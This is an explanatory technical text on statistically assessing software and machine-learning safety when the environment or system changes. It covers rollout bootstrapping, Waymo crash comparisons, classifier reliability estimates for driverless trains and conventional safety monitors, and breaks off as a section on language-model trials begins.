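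The published theorem gives only the limit. In *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) studies unconditional improvement and finds that it supports less pessimistic claims in a broad set of practical situations. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) consider the chance of surviving future operation when the design may be free of faults. There too, the old record helps most while there is still little operating experience after the change, and its benefit has limits.

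### When the condition can be argued

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues contrast two changes of system. In the first, engineers find weaknesses in A, design B to remove them, and use fault tree analysis (which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it) to show that B is safer. The doubt is then whether the analysis contains mistakes. If these are equally likely whether A is good or bad, the condition holds. The independent safety monitor is similar.

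In the second, B is a plug-in replacement, built separately to the same requirements by better methods. Past projects may show that a randomly chosen product of the new methods is more reliable than a randomly chosen product of the old ones 90% of the time. This evidence supports only the plain version. Suppose that 90% of old products have a pfd of 10^-3, the other 10% have a pfd of 10^-6, and every new product has a pfd of 10^-4, so φ is 0.9. If this old product has passed 5,000 demands, it is probably one of those with a pfd of 10^-6, and the chance that the replacement is at least as good falls to 6%, even though the replacement's pfd is still 10^-4.

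Even a sound design improvement can fail the condition when A is nearly perfect. For example, a monitor might halve the failures of the old system but introduce a fault of its own with probability 10^-7 per demand. B is then better than A if X_A is above 2 × 10^-7, and worse if it is below. As A's clean record grows without limit, belief shifts towards ever lower values of X_A, so the theorem comes to rely on the condition in the range where this monitor breaks it. This does little harm in practice, because B's pfd in that range is still at most 2 × 10^-7, but the assessor would need a different formal belief to get credit for that low pfd.

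For a change of environment, the best candidate is a stress test based on known hardware limits, which is harder than real use no matter how reliable the system is. Salako and colleagues allow only the plain version for the off-the-shelf controller in gentler use.

Most moves to a new environment resemble the controller more than the stress test. A very long clean record in A may mean that the program is good, or that the demands on which it fails hardly ever occur in A. More success in A is certain to raise confidence in B only if the doubt about B stays the same as the record grows. That doubt will change if the growing record makes both explanations more likely. The strain detector could run at plant A for years because only one demand in 10,000 fell in the band it mishandled. If the share had been one in a million, the record at plant A would have been even better, but the move to plant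 B would have been just as dangerous.

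## Extending operation step by step in the new environment

Only operation in environment B gives direct evidence of whether the program is worse there, but it also exposes people in B to any failures, so operators usually start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast an operation can grow while the risk of each step stays within a chosen limit.

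Before launch, a company may be able to show that a small fleet of its cars will probably get through the next few months without an accident. The record of those months can then justify a larger fleet. This short-term claim is more modest than a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). A company cannot show before launch that its cars cause fewer than one death per hundred million miles.

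### How far a clean record reaches

The assessor starts with a probability θ that the system is perfect in B. Otherwise it has some unknown pfd, q, above zero. After n failure-free demands, the chance of surviving the next m is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

A single value of q is enough to produce the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that, for any probability distribution of a faulty system's pfd, some single pfd gives the same chance of passing the first n demands and an equal or lower chance of passing all n + m.

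To find the worst q, let u = (1 − q)^n be the chance that a faulty system passes the first n demands, and let k = m/n be the size of the next step relative to the record. The formula becomes

[θ + (1 − θ)u^(1+k)] / [θ + (1 − θ)u].

Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives the lowest chance of surviving the step, c = (1 + k)u^k. Salako and Muhammad obtain the same condition from their general theorem. Eliminating u then gives the prior odds that the assessor needs:

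θ/(1 − θ) = [k/(1 − c)] × [c/(1 + k)]^((1+k)/k).

For a 95% chance of surviving a step five times as long as the record, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.1583^1.2, or 10.95, so θ must be 0.92. In this worst case, a faulty system had a 69% chance of passing the first n demands. After the clean record, the system has a 5.9% chance of being faulty, and a faulty system has an 84% chance of failing during the next step. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the 5% risk of failure during that step.

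The result depends only on the ratio of m to n, so the same θ allows 5,000 more demands after 1,000, or five million more after a million. The table gives the θ required for steps of different sizes, as published by Bishop and colleagues.

| Next step as a multiple of the clean record (k) | θ for a 90% chance of no mishap | θ for 95% | θ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
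| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

At a 95% target, an assessor with θ = 0.82 can double the total amount of operation, while one with θ = 0.93 can multiply it by eleven, so a small error in θ greatly changes the permitted step. If an operator takes a step of k = 10 but θ should have been 0.82, the worst-case risk is 13% instead of 5%.

Prior confidence matters most for the first step, because there is no operating record yet (n = 0). The guaranteed chance of avoiding a mishap is then only θ, however short the step, since a faulty system might fail on its first demand. An assessor with θ = 0.8 therefore cannot use the formula to justify a first month at 10% risk. Bishop and colleagues assume that nobody would start even a small operation without being confident, from other evidence such as simulation and closed-track driving, that a short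 period of use is unlikely to cause harm.

### A rollout schedule

In one example, a company wants to test a self-driving car meant for mass sale. Since nobody would give such a car a substantial probability of perfection, the assessor is instead 80% confident that its accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre, close to the average fatal accident rate for human drivers. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so the first 100 vehicle-months cover a million kilometres. At exactly 10^-8 per kilometre, the chance of an accident over that distance is about 1%. This is small enough, compared with the accepted risk of 10% per step, to treat the car as if it were perfect. With θ = 0.8 and a 90% target, k is 3.

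| Period | Cars on the road | Clean vehicle-months beforehand | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | Not covered by the formula |
| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 13 | 39 |

The paper gives the probability of a mishap in each step as "at most 90%", evidently a slip for 10%. If the company kept tripling the fleet instead of stopping at nine cars, it would have accumulated more than 100 vehicle-months by the end of the fifth month, and the approximation would no longer be safe.

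The 10% risks do not add up indefinitely, because each step has a different worst-case q and a car has only one q. A perfect car never has a mishap, so the chance that the rollout ever produces a mishap is at most 1 − θ. In this example the chance is about 21% over the first million kilometres, including the 1% for a car that only just meets the bound.

The method is better suited to simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine, where a well-verified safety monitor might be perfect. In another example, five such vehicles operate for two years, and θ = 0.92 gives k = 5. If the fleet stayed at five, the clean record would support ten more years at 95% confidence. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the record supports only about ten months, because the larger fleet uses up the permitted operation much faster. Adding three a month for the first year keeps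 this period from falling below 15.4 months.

All of this assumes that later demands resemble earlier ones. Bishop and colleagues warn that one test car cannot sample all the regions where the future fleet will drive, and that driving in summer provides little evidence about driving in winter. Enlarging the fleet therefore often changes the environment. If the larger fleet enters districts that the pilot never visited, the pilot would not have revealed a fault that matters only there, and the guarantee falls back to θ. For θ = 0.92, the risk in the next step is then up to 8% instead of 5%. For an assessor with θ = 0.5 who took a step of only k = 0.2, it is up to 50%.

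The value of θ also has to apply to City B, but after the move from City A, the assessor's beliefs guarantee only φ + θ − 1 there. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95, this reduces the largest step at 95% confidence from about three times City B's record to 1.4 times.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects this way of justifying public operation. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, as do arguments that rely on the system being "probably perfect". The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), state more bluntly that testing without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this.

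The schedule above shows why the objection is a strong one. Suppose the car's true accident rate is 10^-7 per kilometre, ten times the bound the assessor believed. It would have a 98.7% chance of getting through the first 13 vehicle-months without an accident, and a 95% chance of getting through all 52. The company would then put more of these cars on the road and typically discover the problem through an accident after some ten million kilometres. Because such a car is unlikely to have an accident during the pilot, the pilot poses little risk but also provides little evidence against the car. People outside the car bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it.

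Koopman extends the objection to phased releases, in which a company sends new software to part of its fleet before the rest, much as language model developers release a new model to a few users first. The limit of 1 − θ on total risk applies to one unchanged system. If each update can introduce a new fault, each has its own first step and its own doubt about whether it is dangerously worse. Twelve updates in a year, each with a 1% chance of being dangerously worse, give an 11% chance that at least one is. The operator can use the old system's record as evidence for the updated one only by arguing that the update is no worse. Bishop and colleagues accept this condition and note that mass-market cars are currently changing too quickly to meet the assumption of an unchanged system.

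Koopman would prefer to "bootstrap" on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) had already proposed basing deployment decisions on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture, because miles driven alone are not enough.

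### Inevitable doubt

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini thank Koopman for comments on their 2022 paper. They later argue that a safety case can be wrong too, so every new system goes into service with some unproven risk. This argument serves as a reply to Koopman, though they do not answer him by name. It appears in a 2023 talk, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, and a short 2024 paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

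Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is θε + (1 − θ), as in the single-environment case. If the assessor is certain that the pfd is no worse than some value q_H even when the claim is wrong, this falls to

θε + (1 − θ)q_H.

For a claim of 10^-9 held with 99% confidence and q_H = 10^-3, this is 10^-5, or 10,000 times the claimed pfd. Proving a lower ε would make no practical difference, but reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would cut the risk by a factor of ten. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) made a similar point about the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of similar apparent merit had a serious flaw, the chance of such a flaw could matter more than the risk the report calculated.

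Approved systems have sometimes been much worse than their developers believed. The 2022 paper cites the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Since nobody can rule this out before operation, the paper concludes that operators should monitor new systems strictly and introduce them in small numbers. The evidence accumulates slowly. With 80% confidence in a pfd of 10^-5, it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to 10^-4.

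This is a good reason to introduce a system gradually. It does not show that the first step is acceptable, which is the main point of Koopman's objection, and a formula that starts from θ cannot show this. The two sides disagree less about what could show it. Bishop and colleagues recommend "backup" arguments, which make a weaker claim with more confidence in case the main one is wrong. In the example from their talk, 90% confidence in a pfd of 10^-6 leaves a risk of up to 0.1 per mission. If a backup argument established that the pfd could not exceed 10^-3, the risk would be at most about 10^-4. A trained safety driver or a low speed limit could support such an argument for a test car, although the record would then be weaker evidence about driving without them.

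### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides the largest published record of a driverless service expanding from city to city. It was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to start in London later that year (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up nearly a quarter from just over 220 million at the end of March.

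Before Waymo releases a new software or hardware configuration, it reviews the configuration against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operation, and makes a safety case. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). After deployment, Waymo checks the configuration against crash data, and it expects good results in existing cities to build confidence that the same process will work in new ones. In form, this process is closer to Koopman's proposal than to bootstrapping by miles. Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence that determines how much confidence the process deserves before the first driverless trip in a city.

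Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the counties where it operates. It calculates human crash rates from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and weights each area's rate by the share of Waymo's own miles driven there. If h_i is the human crash rate in area i and b_i is that share, the benchmark is Σ b_i·h_i, the same kind of average as the one for X_B. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police. None of these cities has much snow, and the benchmark cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

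On this basis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The next table breaks down the serious and fatal crashes by area. The recorded counts are derived from Waymo's percentages, and the expected counts and upper bounds are calculated from its data.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes expected at the human rate | Crashes recorded | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
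|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32.1 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In four of the five areas, the upper bound is below the human rate. In Atlanta, which Waymo added to its analysis in June 2026, a "100%" reduction is still weak evidence, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of no such crash. The evidence there is already strong for less severe crashes, with 0.81 injury crashes per million miles compared with a human rate of 6.44.

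The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found large differences between cities in its independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, on a small sample.

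Adjusting the human benchmark makes the comparison in each city fairer, but it doesn't predict how the cars will do in the next one. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If Waymo's rate varied in proportion, its 0.67 in San Francisco would imply 0.25 in Los Angeles. The actual rate there is 0.86, more than three times as high and the highest of the five areas. Los Angeles was therefore no easier for the cars, even though it is easier for people. This is a reason not to use human crash rates to support the belief that B is no worse than A. Still, the cars had far fewer injury crashes than people in all five areas. Under the uniform prior for a family of environments, these five successes out of five give a probability of 6/7 that the same will be true in the next city, provided that nobody has reason to expect it to differ.

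### What the mileage supports about fatal crashes

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. At the national rate used in the earlier vehicle examples, 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash over that distance, the 95% upper bound would be ln(20)/271.3 million, or 1.10 × 10^-8 per mile, which is almost exactly the human rate. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it would have reached the classical requirement of 275 million miles within days.

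But the three recorded crashes in the serious category could include fatal ones. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.7 × 10^-8, and three would raise it to 2.9 × 10^-8. The comparison is also rough because the national rate counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more severe crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

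The total also combines several cities and many software versions. Waymo explains that dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and the combined figure is reasonable for judging the service's past effect on safety, but it does not directly establish the fatality rate of the current software in a new city. In Atlanta, the cars have driven 8.6 million miles without a fatal crash. From those miles alone, the 95% upper bound on the fatality rate is 3.5 × 10^-7 per mile, or 32 times the national human rate. An assessor who was 90% confident before launch that the cars met the engineering goal there, a hundred times safer than people, could now claim 90.8% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, but almost all of that confidence would still come from the prior.

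### Reducing supervision in steps

An operator can also keep the early risk low by supervising every decision at first and relaxing the supervision as the record grows. Suppose an AI system prescribes topical treatments for acne without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions after the patient has received the prescription. From then on, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

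During the first stage, this arrangement largely avoids Koopman's objection, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. The operator can therefore collect evidence without relying on a high θ. With one prescription per patient and no errors, the classical 95% bound on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0% after 100 patients, and

1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6% after 500.

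A system with an error rate of 0.6% would make about 60 errors among the next 10,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable for mild topical treatments, where most errors probably do little harm, but it would not be for drugs with dangerous side effects. If the physician, who serves as the oracle, misses half the errors, the bound after 500 patients doubles to 1.2%.

The second stage is four times as long as the first. To guarantee a 95% chance of no errors in it, an assessor would need θ = 0.91 for a system that had just treated 100 patients correctly. The last stage has no fixed number of patients, so the guaranteed chance of never making an error falls back towards θ. Any problem then has to be found through the weekly sample, which may take a long time if errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.6%, a sample of 20 prescriptions would include an error in only about one week in nine.

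The first 500 patients may not represent later ones either. A kind of patient who makes up one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from the first 500. If the system always prescribes wrongly for such patients, it could easily complete both supervised stages without an error and then harm ten of the next 10,000 people it treats.

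## Learned components with a defined task

A camera system that detects obstacles in front of a driverless train has a well-defined task, as a reactor's protection system does. But engineers train a neural network to do it instead of writing the rules themselves. The network is a formula with a very large number of parameters, which they adjust using labelled images until most of its answers match the labels. Nobody can tell from the finished parameters which images it will get wrong. A wrong answer is still a failure on a demand, so the earlier formulas apply. However, it is difficult to know which classes of demand to use, whether the pfd within each class stays the same, and whether a retrained network is still the same system.

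Bishop's earlier rescaling method, which compares how often each segment of code runs in the two environments, is of no use for neural networks. Thomas and Conrad (2025) point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that a network's code usually has such a simple structure that a single random input can run most of it. The execution ratios are therefore about 1 for any two environments, however different the images.

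### Dividing the inputs into cells

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide its possible inputs into thousands of small cells and estimate the pfd as

pfd = Σ (share of cell i × q_i).

This is the same weighted average as before, with cells as the classes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) develop the method further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

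Both papers use a puzzle set by the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier must label points in a square as red or green, like simple signals. The estimate takes four steps.

1. The assessor makes the cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct colour. The closest points of different colours are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 of them.
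2. Kernel density estimation gives each cell's share of demands. It replaces every recorded point with a smooth hump and adds up the humps.
3. The assessor draws random points from each cell and counts the wrong answers, which gives q_i. The recorded points in the cell supply the correct colour. If there are none, the classifier's own majority answer counts as correct. If a cell contains both colours, q_i is set to 1.
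4. The assessor adds up the products and combines the uncertainties. If s_i is the share of cell i, and all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

Σ [E(q_i)² × Var(s_i) + E(s_i)² × Var(q_i) + Var(s_i) × Var(q_i)].

The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table shows the first paper's results, including those for the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs).

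| Dataset | Error on test data | Average q_i | Estimated pfd | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | Not given |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | Not given |

For the Siemens points, the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because many demands fall near the boundary between the colours, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

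The upper bounds for the three sets of points look far too low. Both papers assume that the data follow the operational profile, so the error on test data should be an estimate of the pfd. Yet it is nearly four times the upper bound for the Siemens points and almost ten times the bound for the sparse ones. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifiers are robust, but the method may instead be missing failures in empty cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer is wrong too, and the method records no failures there. This would also explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for empty cells is a strong assumption if the classifier does worse than guessing in some regions.

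Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) raise a similar concern in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, which discusses a driverless light railway proposed for Berlin. They warn that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a learned function performs consistently badly.

### Estimating the profile of images

Images have far too many possible cells. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in two already gives about 10^236 cells, almost none of which contain anything like a digit. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore train another network to describe each image with a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10) and to rebuild the image from them. They estimate the profile from these numbers and test the classifier on noisy versions of rebuilt images.

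The profile is still the weakest part of the estimate. In theory, the mean squared error of kernel density estimation shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of data points and d the number of dimensions. Halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times as much in eight and 1,024 times as much in sixteen. The data may also be unrepresentative of use, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples from every category, however often each occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues reply that the profile can come from unlabelled operational data, which are easier to obtain.

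An error in the profile can greatly change the estimated failure rate. For MNIST, weighting by the profile lowers the estimate from 10.7% to 3.65%.

Computing time is another limit. The tests in the first paper cover only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the reported speeds, these would take about 20 and 43 hours respectively. The paper suggests covering 99% of the profile and conservatively setting q_i to 1 for the rest, so the remaining 1% counts in full towards the bound.

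Dong and colleagues test a random sample of cells and calculate a confidence bound. For images, however, they count only the uncertainty from sampling the cells. They treat error in the operational profile as negligible, although it may well be the largest error. By 2026, Tunctürk and colleagues were using a range instead of a single value for each class's share of demands, but only for a few broad classes of demand on language models.

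### From cells to a prior belief

Dong and colleagues place the estimate within a safety argument for the whole system. One of their cases is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. Engineers list what could go wrong, such as a collision or a missed cable, and use a fault tree to work out how often each component may fail. The assessor must then use the cell-based estimate to show that the classifier fails no more often than the fault tree allows. Most of this part of the argument concerns how rigorously the assessor has carried out the four steps.

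The estimate can also supply a prior belief for CBI. According to Zhao and colleagues, the earlier work on self-driving vehicles explained how to use such a belief but not where to get one for a learned component. The upper bound for the Siemens points could be read as a belief with ε = 0.0049 and θ = 0.975. With that belief, CBI would need 182 failure-free demands in operation to support a required bound of 0.01 at 99% confidence, while the classical test would need 459.

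This θ is valid only if the method's assumptions hold, and the simple version has six of them. An assessor who thinks there is an 80% chance that they all hold can justify a θ of only about 0.78. The requirement then rises to 648 demands, more than the classical test needs. Even an 80% chance seems high for this classifier, given its test error of 1.8%.

### Whether statistics are enough for railways

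Braband and Schäbe earlier analysed proven-in-use claims for ordinary software. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they treat a trained network as a statistical model fitted to data. Such a model has some probability of error even if the hardware and code work perfectly, so they allocate it part of the system's permitted probability of failure on demand (pfd). At SIL 1, they divide the permitted pfd of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm.

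Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurement follows a normal distribution in each group, and the program learns the mean and spread from samples. The assessor calculates the chance of a dangerous error, α, using the least favourable mean and spread within their confidence limits. Each of the two true values has a probability γ of lying outside its limit, so the condition is

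α + 2γ ≤ 0.05,

which α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125 satisfy. This works because the assessor knows the form of the distribution, and for camera images nobody does.

Even two-dimensional data can be difficult. In 2021 Siemens Mobility ran a student competition based on its coloured points, with a target of one dangerous misclassification in 1,000. None of the 32 entries contained a theoretical argument that met the target, and more than half of the classifiers did worse on new data than their developers had estimated. The organisers had supplied correct labels and kept the distribution constant, which real projects can't count on.

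Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen*, compare a statistical safety case with an analytical one. For the statistical case, developers freeze the trained network and test it on data with known answers, perhaps by running it alongside the existing system without giving it control. A run of n correct decisions then gives the usual classical upper bound on the probability of error, 3/n at 95% confidence. They consider this feasible where data are easy to collect automatically, but generally only for low safety integrity levels such as SIL 1. Higher levels usually require an analytical model of how the data arise, for example from the physics of a sensor.

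Counting every camera picture as a separate decision makes the task look easier than it is. Under the formula, a bound of 10^-4 takes about 30,000 correct decisions, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces that many pictures in 50 minutes. But successive pictures show almost the same scene, usually an empty track. The relevant demands are obstacles, and few appear in that time.

Braband and Schäbe also require the operating environment to stay the same. Their statistical argument can therefore be enough for a function with modest safety requirements in one environment, but it gives no way to use the record from that environment in another.

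### Driverless regional trains

The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for detecting obstacles from a driverless regional train. According to Thomas and Conrad, the project considers a pfd of 1% an appropriate objective. The comparison with human drivers is unsettled. The simple assumption that drivers make one error per thousand hours leads to strict requirements, but a 2024 study of accidents found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

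A bound of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 failure-free tests, which is a manageable number. The tests still have to resemble real encounters with obstacles, and these are so rare that developers have to stage or simulate many of them. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 possible concerns about learned functions and report that the project could not demonstrate a solution to four of them:

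- differences between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in unusual cases
- uncertainty in the network's answers
- changes in the data during operation.

The first means that q_i may differ between the tests and real use, the second that some classes may be missing from the tests, and the last that the profile may change. Methods exist for some of these problems, but the project had not yet applied them. The project dismissed a further concern, that the meaning of an "obstacle" might change, reasoning that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable, but how often people are on the track can still change.

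Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets and testing each separately. These sets could serve as classes of demand. With 50 classes whose shares in B were unknown, a bound of 1% would take about 15,000 tests. Even then, Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component on its own to reach only a low level of safety integrity.

### Small changes to the input

Researchers can often make a classifier change its answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. They call such images adversarial examples. If such a small change can cause a failure, the q_i may differ between A and B, but every reweighting formula requires them to be the same.

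Such changes usually leave the correct answer the same. In the image collections that researchers have examined, images with different labels are so far apart that the safe cell radius is about three to seven times the size of change used in typical robustness tests. The classifier's answer is less stable. Random noise raised the failure rate from 2.35% on the original MNIST test images to an estimated 3.65%, and from 8.5% to 23.4% for CIFAR10. The comparison is rough because the noisy images came from rebuilt versions of the datasets, but it suggests that noise can almost triple the failure rate without moving any image into another class.

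A different camera or a wet lens could have a similar effect in environment B. The class shares could stay the same, so that S = 1, while the pfd rises within every class. If no q_i rises by more than a factor K, then

X_B ≤ K × S × X_A.

K would have to be at least 2.7 for noise like that in the CIFAR10 tests. The assessor cannot determine how large K should be from A's images alone, and needs either labelled images from B or reliable measurements of how B's images differ from A's.

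A component can have adversarial examples without having a high pfd. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, object that testers are likely to waste effort on examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use, and propose searching for those that are relatively likely to occur. This makes sense for natural variation, but the cell method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and real changes in lighting may not be.

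A probability of failure on demand (pfd) estimated from random tests does not make sense if somebody can choose the inputs. An attacker who finds one image that fools the classifier can present it every time, which raises the pfd for those demands to 1. Random tests can easily miss such an image. If the inputs that cause failure fill a millionth of a cell of the input space, 10,000 random samples from that cell have only a 1% chance of finding one.

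### What survives retraining

Developers retrain a network by adjusting its parameters with new data. This can change its answers on any input, including those unrelated to the problem they wanted to fix. Dong and colleagues trained one CIFAR10 classifier normally and another on adversarial examples. The second was much more robust, but its error on ordinary test images was 16.3%, compared with 8.5% for the first.

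In their 2020 vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining of a component like a move to another country. Either may change the failure rate, so the old record supports claims about the new version only through φ. Suppose an obstacle detector has a required bound of 0.01 and an engineering goal of 0.001, with θ = φ = 0.9, and the old version has recognised 299 obstacles without a failure. With that record, 95% confidence in the new version requires 134 failure-free tests instead of 173.

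The recorded inputs may be more useful than the old results. If the company kept the images and knows the correct answers, it can run the new version on all of them. The estimated profile also still applies, because it describes the environment rather than the network. Replaying old inputs works for a component that only classifies images, but it works less well for a driving system, because a different steering decision would have changed what the cameras recorded next.

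Braband and Schäbe require that developers never test a network on data they used to train it. This can leave much less of the operating record for testing, because images from operation are also valuable for training. If a company has 46,000 recorded demands and trains on 30,000 of them, 16,000 remain for testing. A failure-free replay of those 16,000 supports a bound of 2.9 × 10^-4 at 99% confidence, instead of the 10^-4 that all 46,000 would support.

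Using the same images to choose among many versions weakens the evidence further. A version with a pfd of exactly 2.9 × 10^-4 has a 1% chance of passing all 16,000. If developers try 50 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### Safety monitors that do not learn

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment of the network. The operator can use the network only where errors have no serious consequences, or a simple conventional system can check every decision that could be dangerous and block the unsafe ones.

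Engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional methods, so it can supply θ, as in the vehicle example. If the monitor never lets an unsafe action through, the whole system is safe whatever the network does. The probability that the system is perfect is therefore at least the probability that the monitor is. With θ = 0.9, a bound of 10^-3 at 99% confidence takes 2,397 failure-free demands instead of 4,603. This θ still holds after the network is retrained, and after a move to B if the monitor's specification covers the conditions there.

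As with conventional software, the monitor can also supply φ when engineers add it to an unchanged network in an unchanged environment. But if they also retrain the network, φ has to cover both changes.

If the monitor is imperfect, its value depends on which mistakes the network makes. Zhao and colleagues note that changes to the learned part affect which failures a monitor has to catch. In an invented example, the monitor misses one in 10,000 unsafe commands of type 1 but half of the unsafe commands of type 2.

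| Probability per demand | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command of type 1 | 10^-3 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Unsafe command of type 2 | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Any unsafe command | 1.01 × 10^-3 | 7 × 10^-4 |
| Unsafe command that the monitor misses | 5.1 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |

Retraining reduces the number of unsafe commands by almost a third, so a test of the network alone would have shown an improvement. However, the system's pfd becomes nearly 20 times as high.

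Some tasks are much easier to monitor than others. The underwater robot carries a sonar, so a simple rule could stop it whenever it comes too close to something, without identifying the object. This rule would help prevent collisions, but it would not reveal that the robot had failed to recognise a cable it was supposed to inspect.

Obstacle detection on a train is a harder case. Zeller and Schnitzer say that conventional automation alone is not enough for this task, and a simple monitor that could do it reliably would make the network unnecessary. Thomas and Conrad suggest other safeguards, such as combining several different networks, comparing their results with maps, and watching for unfamiliar inputs. These may catch many errors, but a high θ is harder to justify for them than for a simple, fully verified monitor. Different networks, for instance, may fail on the same images if their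 training data had the same gaps. Engineers also can't make up for a weak monitor by having it brake whenever there is any doubt, because avoiding unjustified emergency braking is one of the usual safety goals for these trains.

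## Pre-deployment trials of general-purpose AI models

Detecting obstacles is a single task, but people use a general-purpose language model for almost any task they can describe, such as writing code, summarising contracts or interpreting a blood test. As an agent, it can also edit files and send messages. Its developer tests it and then decides whether the results justify releasing it. The trials are environment A, and public use is environment B. "Failure" here means a severe one, such as breaking into another company's computers or giving someone usable instructions for a weapon. Ordinary mistakes are frequent enough to count directly.

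### The arithmetic of scale

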